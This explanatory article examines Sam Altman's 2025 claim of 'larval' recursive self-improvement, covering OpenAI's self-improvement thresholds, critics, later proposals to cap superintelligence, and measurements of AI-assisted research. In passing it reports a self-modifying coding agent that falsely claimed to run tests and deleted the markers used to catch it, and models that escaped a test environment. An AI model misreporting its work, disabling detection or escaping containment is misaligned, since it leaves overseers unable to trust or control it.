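# Sam Altman's claim that AI had begun a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement

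## What Altman wrote about AI improving AI

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on his personal blog on 10 June 2025, discussed where artificial intelligence was heading. He wrote that existing AI tools would from then on help people build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected the transition to feel manageable to the people living through it.

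Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which is then better at making the next AI. The human share of the work can vary widely. Researchers may do most of the thinking and hand some of the coding to AI. In full RSI, AI does the research itself with little or no human direction.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes his conclusion that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Altman applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to a much earlier point, when people are still the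 designers, whereas the process Good described starts only after a machine has overtaken them.

He also used the terms "takeoff" and "singularity." A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study the subject disagree about whether it would be gradual, with years of visible intermediate stages, or fast, taking months or less. Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, uses the word more narrowly to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and places Altman in the slow or "slowish" camp. A singularity is a time when technology changes faster than people can follow or predict. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, it involves an unmistakable break (Fortune, 2026), whereas Altman's version begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal.

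### The passage, statement by statement

Altman opens the essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole; nothing that crosses it can get back out.) The passage on AI research comes later and takes up two short paragraphs, which run as follows.

| What Altman wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Scientists say they are "two or three times more productive" than before AI | Report about the present, at second hand |
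| People can use advanced AI "to do faster AI research" | Claim about the present, with no amount |
| "We may be able to discover" better algorithms and new physical bases for computing | Possibility |
| If a decade's research takes a year, or a month, the rate of progress will be "quite different" | Conditional |
| "From here on", existing tools will help to find insights and to create better AI | Forecast |
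| This is not an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code" | Limit on the claim |
| It is nevertheless "a larval version" of RSI | Label for what has begun |

The two sets of numbers in the passage are far apart. Doing a decade of research in a year is a tenfold speedup, and doing it in a month is a 120-fold speedup. A twofold or threefold gain, even if it held for a whole field, would shorten a decade's research to between three and five years. Altman presents the larger figures as a hypothetical and does not derive them from the smaller one. His conditional claim is hard to dispute, since doing research ten times faster would obviously change the rate of progress.

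The "larval" sentence also relies on a forecast. It is in the present tense, but "this" refers to what the tools "will" do from here on. A close reading suggests Altman was describing a stage that had only just begun.

Altman offers little evidence for this claim. He cites the scientists' reports and makes general remarks about what AI could do by mid-2025. He says that systems were "smarter than people in many ways" and notes the arrival of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. He adds that the AI of 2025 would have sounded implausible in 2020. These remarks make it believable that AI is useful to researchers, but they do not show how much faster AI research was going.

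The productivity figure is the only one that comes close to measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research, and Altman gives no source for it. He does not say how many scientists he had heard from, in which fields, or how they arrived at "two or three times". The figure also covers scientists in general, and a chemist writing up results in half the time is not evidence about the training of language models. Even AI researchers who double their own output may not double the pace of the field, because experiments also need computing power, which AI tools do not increase by writing code. Altman's company could have measured its own research, and he gave specific figures elsewhere in the essay, where he wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water.

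Altman had been using numbers of this size since at least 2022. That year, before ChatGPT came out, he told the investor Reid Hoffman, in *AI for the Next Era*, that tools which suggest research directions and write code were already appearing, "so we can be twice as productive". In a May 2023 conversation with Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, transcribed by AssemblyAI, he imagined an assistant that would speed up individual scientists "by a factor of three or five or ten or whatever". He called that the "boring" way for AI to help science. The exciting way was a system that reads the literature, thinks of new ideas, tests some of them in simulation and emails a scientist to ask for a laboratory experiment. By 2025 he was saying that scientists had reported the boring kind of speedup to him. They may well have done so, but the number looks more like a rule of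 thumb than a measurement.

Readers questioned the figure immediately. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) considered whether such a gain should show up in people's pay. He asked OpenAI's o3 pro model and summarized its reasons for expecting a raise of maybe 10 percent, delayed by years. If that reasoning is right, wages could not confirm the figure, nor would flat wages refute it.

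Right after the "larval" sentence, Altman names two further loops. In the financial loop, which he treats as already under way, AI creates economic value that pays for more data centers, which run more powerful AI. The other loop is physical, and he says only that it is not "that far off". If people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots can then run the supply chain, from mining and trucking to factories, and produce more robots, chip plants and data centers, he writes that the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". He uses the same words about a decade's research. These two loops would supply the first with computing power, which research tools cannot provide. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter commentary, describes the loops combining in the late 2020s, with robots entering their own supply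 chains as the larval form "matures". This fairly describes where Altman thought things were going, though nearly all of it lay in the future when he wrote.

### A weak reading and a strong one

Altman's claim could mean only that AI tools help AI researchers. A stronger reading is that each generation of AI already brings the next one sooner without people having to drive the process.

The wording of the passage supports the weak reading. Altman writes that the tools "aid us in creating better AI systems", so people still do the creating, and he explicitly rules out the autonomous case. Kahn read him this way within days. Others, or at least their headline writers, did not. In the headline of IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'*, Altman says AI is "Already Rewriting Its Own Code", but the article quotes him denying it.

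Some AI did rewrite its own code at the time, in a way that falls between the two readings. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI had presented a few weeks before the essay. This coding agent takes a standard programming test, reads the logs of its performance, then proposes and makes one change to its own code. The new version then takes the test. Versions that work go into an archive, even if they score lower than their parent, and later rounds can start from any of them, which keeps the search from getting stuck. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-Bench, a common coding benchmark, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the system had improved the program around the model, not the model itself. People had also chosen the test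 that counted as success.

In an interview with Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang set a similar standard for genuine RSI and said that faster coding did not meet it. He said a self-improving system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. It would also have to judge its own results well. Yang thought AI still met neither requirement in the summer of 2026, because people had to decide which part of the code it should improve and then check the results.

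If "larval" means only that the tools are useful, Altman's claim is true but not very interesting. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and few people would call that the start of a singularity. But a larva is an early form of something that will grow up, and that sense of the word fits the essay's first line, in which the takeoff has already started. So the claim has a modest part about 2025, which the wording supports, and a much larger part about what those tools will become. The essay's evidence is almost entirely about the modest part.

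### OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI had defined AI self-improvement eight weeks before Altman's essay, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The framework sets rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and it tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defines self-improvement as an AI system's ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability", which is broad enough to include the "larval" form Altman described.

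There are two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At that point, OpenAI writes, self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and the company must tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two signs is enough:

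- a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI treats as the leading indicator;
- a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months". This is the lagging indicator. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

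Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls fit for the Critical level, its rule on reaching it is to halt further development.

OpenAI thus kept the phrase "recursively self improving" for full automation, while Altman used nearly the same phrase, with "larval" in front, for something well short of that. He did not say in the essay whether OpenAI's models had reached even the High level. He also presented the prospect of doing a decade's AI research in a year as a reason for excitement. That would be ten times the old pace, twice the speed that marks the Critical level, and he did not mention that OpenAI's own rules might require it to stop before getting there.

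The threshold may do little to restrain anyone. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) argues that the speed test triggers too late, after about three years' worth of progress (seven months at five times the 2024 pace), and notes that Anthropic, a rival lab, used a factor of two. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" or says how many months "several" is. This lack of definition is a bigger problem in Altman's essay, which gives no test for when self-improvement is no longer "larval".

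### What Altman had said before

Altman had written about AI improving AI before 2025. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called recursive self-improvement "a powerful force" and superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. In part 2, he suggested that regulators could require a human to step in at each iteration of any self-improving software, though he was not optimistic that such rules would prevent more than accidents. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* was more optimistic and, as the Marketing AI Institute recounts, described a "recursive loop of innovation" in which smart machines help people build smarter ones.

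In February 2023 Altman wrote again about how fast AI might advance, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay for OpenAI. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman thought that an AGI able to "accelerate its own progress" might bring major changes surprisingly fast. Even if the transition began slowly, he expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", and he thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. This is less reassuring than the "one smooth curve" of the 2025 essay.

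Around the same time, an interviewer asked Altman whether AI was close to improving itself so fast that it would take off. His answer is the closest precursor to the "larval" passage. He expected "a much fuzzier boundary", with AI helping with more and more of the improvement loop while "humans will still be driving it", and he thought this would continue for a long time. He said he had never believed in a takeoff that lasts a day or a month.

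In a footnote to his 2024 book *On the Edge*, the writer Nate Silver describes self-improving AI as training an AI to make a better AI. He reports that even Altman called the possibility "really scary" and told him that OpenAI was not pursuing it. Taken at face value, this contradicts what Altman published a year later. In *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement*, a forum writer found the footnote baffling, because automating AI research had seemed to be part of OpenAI's plan all along, and guessed that Silver and Altman had misunderstood each other. A commenter on the post suggested that Altman meant only a system that changes itself continuously with no human step in between, not one model helping people to build the next.

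That second explanation would make the footnote consistent with the "fuzzier boundary" and the essay's disclaimer, but it is still a guess. Only the words "really scary" are Altman's own, and the rest is Silver's paraphrase of a private conversation. The footnote is therefore weak evidence that Altman ever promised to stay away from RSI. It is better evidence of how loosely people were using the term a year before he applied it to tools his company was already selling.

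## The case for a gentle takeoff and the case against it

Altman uses the word "gentle" only in the title of his essay. In the text he predicts that living through the singularity will "probably" feel "impressive but manageable". Some readers found that believable. Others agreed that a takeoff had started but expected it to go badly, and a third group doubted that it had started at all.

### Why Altman expected a manageable transition

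Altman argues from how people had reacted to AI so far. By June 2025 it could write a good paragraph, produce a small program or help with a diagnosis, and he thought most people were "pretty used to it" after some initial shock. They were now asking when it would write a whole novel, create a company or find cures. He expects wonders to keep becoming routine "and then table stakes", the minimum that everyone takes for granted.

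Altman also argues that from any point on an exponential curve, growth looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so the future looks more dramatic than it will feel when it comes. As a check, he points to the previous five years. In 2020, a description of the AI of 2025 would have sounded like an upheaval, yet people lived through those years without one.

Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear. But he expects the world to get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before, and he thinks a new social contract will emerge gradually. People found new work after the industrial revolution. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and Altman hopes future jobs will seem just as fake to people today. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI, because they care about what other people think and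 do but don't care much about machines.

Nearly all of this is about how change feels and how people find work, but people can get used to a technology that nobody controls. Altman addresses control in a separate two-step plan near the end. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it too much in any person, company or country. His case for a manageable transition therefore depends on solving alignment, and he does not say how to do it.

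In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis was sympathetic to the idea of a gentle takeoff because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. He also read Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been warning of mass unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56 percent of experts. Making superintelligence sound inevitable but incremental could calm such fears. Pethokoukis doubted the short timeline, since he saw no sign of it in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. His historical point is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and law firms, but it has less force inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as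 the model is ready.

Seven months after the essay, the blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, interpreted Altman's phrase "past the event horizon" as a reference to Codex, the coding agent OpenAI had released on 16 May 2025, less than four weeks before the essay. The blogger regards Codex as the first step in a plan to automate AI research completely, and rejects the usual assumption that Altman was simply impressed by how fast models were improving.

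OpenAI made parts of this public in October 2025, when it announced that it wanted an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The rest is inference. prinz dates the start of the project to March 2025, partly because OpenAI added self-improvement to its Preparedness Framework that April, and partly because the two target dates fall exactly 18 and 36 months after March. But prinz also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that an automated researcher had been the goal "for a couple years now", which would put the start well before Codex. Altman's essay mentions neither Codex nor the plan. Its closest remark is that, with the arrival of agents, "writing computer code will never be the same".

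If prinz is right, the "larval" claim had a schedule behind it that outsiders can check. The schedule also makes a gentle takeoff seem less likely, because its goal is to automate the researchers' work within three years of the essay.

### A takeoff that has started but will not be gentle

Mowshowitz went through the essay passage by passage. He accepted for the sake of argument that takeoff had started, then asked whether the rest followed.

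Altman had remarked that the world was "much less weird" than one might expect so close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz answered that the world starts to look weird when superintelligence is built, not when it is close. An exponential process seems uneventful for most of its course, so 2025 would look quiet before either a gentle takeoff or a catastrophic one. He also thought some of the calm came from people not yet knowing what the tools could do. By this argument, the calm is not evidence for either outcome.

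He was similarly unimpressed by Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. People did all of that in 1000 BCE, so the assurance only means that people will be alive.

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that nobody adapts to being dead, to losing the resources they need to live, or to competing with something far more capable than they are. He thinks the industrial revolution is a poor guide because earlier machines were tools that let people do more. A superintelligence would be more capable than any person, so it could also do any new kind of job that appeared. He cites chess, where a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a short while after computers overtook people, but then the person stopped adding anything.

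This objection is strong because it relies on Altman's own forecast of superintelligence, though a reader who expects AI to remain a tool can ignore it. Mowshowitz allows an exception for things that only count if a human does them, such as chess, since people still want to play other people. Altman relies on the same exception when he says that people don't care much about machines. They disagree about whether such work could occupy most of the population, and whether the people doing it would keep any power. Mowshowitz expects that a very rich society would treat its poorer members well, but he points out that nothing would force it to.

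The two-step plan's call to "solve the alignment problem" states a goal but no method for reaching it. Mowshowitz also finds the steps contradictory. If AI systems everywhere act on what people collectively want, it is hard to see how individual users can also have wide freedom to direct them, and someone must decide what the collective wants. Altman leaves these questions to society and urges it to start discussing them soon. Mowshowitz thinks a singularity can stay gentle only if people find the right answers.

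Eli Lifland, a forecaster, objected to how Altman describes alignment. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which puts a user's short-term wish to keep scrolling ahead of what the user wants in the long run. Lifland was more worried that people would be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish called Altman "wildly optimistic" but replied that he had named the right target, because a method for giving AI long-term goals would also be a method for giving it goals at all. Lifland then narrowed his complaint to the example. Mowshowitz's comments on the feeds help explain why he had a point. The feeds do what their companies want, and engineers already know how to make them serve users better, but the companies choose not to. A reader who takes the feeds as typical will conclude that alignment is mostly a matter of business incentives, while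 Lifland fears that nobody will know how to do it.

Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wrote that the singularity would be "a million things at once, or a trillion", and would destroy nearly everything that people value. He gave no argument for this in the quoted post, but Mowshowitz defended him against the common retort that nothing like this has happened yet. Mowshowitz argued that the lack of such effects so far is little evidence of how severe the singularity will be when it comes.

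### Doubts about the premise

Robin Hanson, an economist, challenged the essay's productivity figure. If scientists were two or three times more productive, he asked, wouldn't their wages be two or three times higher too? When someone asked why they should be, he answered, "Supply and demand." According to textbook economics, an employer in a competitive market who could hire a scientist with triple the output at the old salary would make a large profit, so rivals would bid the salary up.

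Science is not much like that market, for the reasons in the o3 pro answer that Mowshowitz summarized: institutions fix pay scales, contracts change slowly, employers keep part of any gain, and scientists may spend the time they save on something else. Still, Hanson was right to look for evidence of the gain outside scientists' own reports. Pethokoukis also overstated the number as "productivity gains of 200–300 percent", which would mean three or four times the old output.

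Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of building ever-larger models, responded within hours. Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* reports that he accused Altman of making bigger and bigger promises and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after deceiving investors, had done the same. Altman replied that he respected Marcus's "commitment to the bit". The exchange was about Altman's credibility and has little bearing on whether AI was speeding up AI research.

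Ars Technica's column *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?*, published the following spring (2026), was no less critical. It compares Altman's statements to a teenager's first science fiction novel and sums up the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair, because the essay mentions lost jobs and unsolved safety problems. The column's better complaint is that Altman answers most of the downsides the same way, by saying that people get used to things quickly.

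Other critics objected to Altman's choice of words. In July 2026 Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, whether the break-in proved Altman right. Jackson said loss of control was only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

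Jackson's standard is stricter than the RSI loop requires. An AI with no goals of its own could still speed up progress enormously if it carried out AI research on instructions and did it better than people. I. J. Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at designing machines, whatever its reasons. Jackson has shown that Altman uses "singularity" to mean something milder than many people do, but that doesn't settle how fast the loop is running.

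Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. In the larval version, it is probably a whole company, including its researchers, models and computers, rather than any AI system. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes a related point about Altman's singularity. If it begins while people are in charge and life seems normal, every new AI ability can count as another sign of it, and it is hard to imagine what would count against it.

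### From a forecast to a policy

Altman's later statements moved toward the view of those who had told him the takeoff would not be gentle by itself. The shift began with OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, five months after the essay. The company still expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant". AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a person in conversation, and not much had changed. But OpenAI also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of RSI.

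OpenAI described two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press, and society has time to adapt with ordinary policy. In the other, superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, and ordinary regulation can probably do little. Governments would then have to coordinate closely, including on self-improving AI. Altman's essay had combined the superintelligence of the second school with the comfortable adaptation of the first. OpenAI now treated the two schools as separate cases and did not say which it expected.

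Altman was slower to change his tone. In *Our principles*, an April statement for OpenAI, Altman (2026) wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". But ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that on the July podcast he expected the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He also called the futures that some rival companies described "quite terrifying".

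By early September, Altman was saying that RSI might come sooner than people expected, according to an interview reported in Xu Chao's *Altman谈下一代模型* ("Altman on the next generation of models"). OpenAI had paused a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success, because the model's abilities were growing faster than the company's safety work. If RSI did come early, he would prefer to delay OpenAI's stock market listing, since shareholder pressure could make it harder to stop training for safety reasons. In November he told the *New York Times* that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

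Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the formal proposal on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind.

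OpenAI suggests measuring how smart a model is by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed the measure a week earlier as a basis for future efforts to pace development, and had published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it "a good candidate for one such metric" and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. He also notes that the score describes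 the base model, before later training. A limit based on it could miss gains from reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused.

The proposal contains no number. Constantin notes that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty, although it does tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal includes a measure and a principle for setting the first threshold, both of which the 2025 essay lacked. But no company could break such a rule until somebody supplies the missing details.

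A week later Altman applied the idea to self-improvement. In a podcast interview with the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December, he said his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong" was "not super-high". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he wanted limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, and that he expected to relax them eventually because "people will get smarter". It is unclear who would impose the limits, since Sanders reports that Altman looked to governments, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he asked AI companies to agree among themselves. Altman also said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", but in July he had said it was already inside the singularity, so these phrases are a poor guide to how far he thought AI had progressed.

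In June 2025, Altman expected a manageable transition because progress is smooth and people adapt. By December 2026, he thought this would require people to agree to hold AI back, which would be unnecessary if smooth progress and adaptation were enough.

On one reading, Altman never changed his mind. He had written in 2023 that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and the essay says that "we do need to solve the safety issues" and ends with a wish, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". One can also argue that he called only the larval stage gentle and that his later doubts are about full RSI, which the essay carefully distinguished from that stage. He had also long spoken of limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 he, Brockman and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever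 wanted the public to set them democratically. In 2025 he wanted society to decide on "broad bounds".

This reading explains Altman's preference for a gradual transition under human control, which does seem constant, but it doesn't explain his support for a cap on how smart AI systems may become. The bounds of 2023 and 2025 governed what the systems would do for their users, and the essay's smooth curve continues through superintelligence, well past the larval stage. Altman called his support for a cap a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist", which is an odd way to describe something he had believed all along. In 2025 he planned to solve alignment and then make superintelligence as widely available as possible, whereas the November 2026 proposal warns that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted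 in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

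## How much AI speeds up AI research

Altman's modest claim is that AI tools help people do AI research. Judging how much this matters requires knowing the research speedup, which is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances with AI help than without it. A tool can make one task ten times faster and barely change the research speedup if that task was a small part of the work. In June 2025, most of the public evidence came from single tasks.

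### What outsiders could see in June 2025

The best example was AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2025, four weeks before the essay. A person gives it a starting program and an automatic test that scores versions of it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the next round. Google DeepMind tried it on code that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the multiplication, which made that code 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

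Gemini had therefore shortened the training of Gemini, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But a 1 percent cut in training time makes training only about 1.01 times as fast, and training is just one part of making a model. Google DeepMind reported a bigger saving in labor, with days of automated experiments replacing the weeks that experts had needed to optimize such code. That saving depends on a test that a computer can run by itself, which much research lacks. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

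The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that raised its own benchmark score from 20 to 50 percent, had a much faster loop. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. A version in which the program making the changes stayed fixed improved less, so letting the agent rewrite itself did help. But the benchmark tests software bug fixing, and nobody had shown that the improved agent was better at AI research. The agent also falsely reported that it had run tests, and when the developers asked it to stop, one version deleted the markers they were using to detect the false reports.

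Neither project estimates how much AI speeds up a whole company's research. The only indication Altman's readers had was his remark that scientists felt "two or three times more productive".

### How far to trust people's own estimates

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, was running a randomized trial when the essay appeared and published the results a month later. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They brought 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI tools from early 2025 than when they could not. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

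Those tools are long obsolete, and the developers knew their code so well that AI had less to offer them than it would offer a newcomer, so the 19 percent slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant to Altman's figure. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it and felt like 80, an error of about 1.5 times. If Altman's scientists were wrong by the same factor, their "two or three times" would be between 1.3 and 2. Scientists may judge their time better or worse than programmers do, but their real gain could be much smaller than the one they reported.

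METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. It reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that it could not get a reliable estimate because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it, so the trial lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Among developers from the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For new recruits, it estimated a 4 percent cut, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, possibly by much more than these estimates.

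METR then turned to other methods, including a survey published in May 2026. METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The two can differ because people may use AI for things that were hardly worth doing before. METR called surveys "flawed but useful" and warned that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately. That month it also reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

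Altman's figure was about scientists in general, who don't use AI evenly across their work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI paper, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and faster reading doesn't shorten a month-long experiment. The scientists also followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, for instance to have it checked or revised, which uses up some of the time saved. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, but that is little evidence of how much faster they were already working.

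### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures about their own research. Some measure inputs, such as how long agents run or how much they cost. Others measure activity, such as code written or tasks finished. Few measure how quickly the models get better, which is what Altman's claim is about.

OpenAI published its first set of figures on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The ratio measures input, so an agent that works for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday.

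OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an automated research "intern" by that September. By "intern" it meant a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements of what the agents can do and doesn't include a rate of progress. The agents still needed human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

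The same publication reports that several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, when staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power by then. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

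OpenAI released a second publication, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure activity. Researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

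The averages also don't show how much results vary between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. A company that automates monitoring still needs engineers for complex inference code.

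OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff. The median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much each. But this is another self-report, and nobody had to make the trade. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

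In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to estimate how much of its research its model Claude was doing, using an automation scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development") describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude examined how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was.

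By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but more than 90 percent involved at least collaboration with AI. The index measures activity, and Claude rated its own contribution. The index also doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a task without finishing it any sooner than a person would have.

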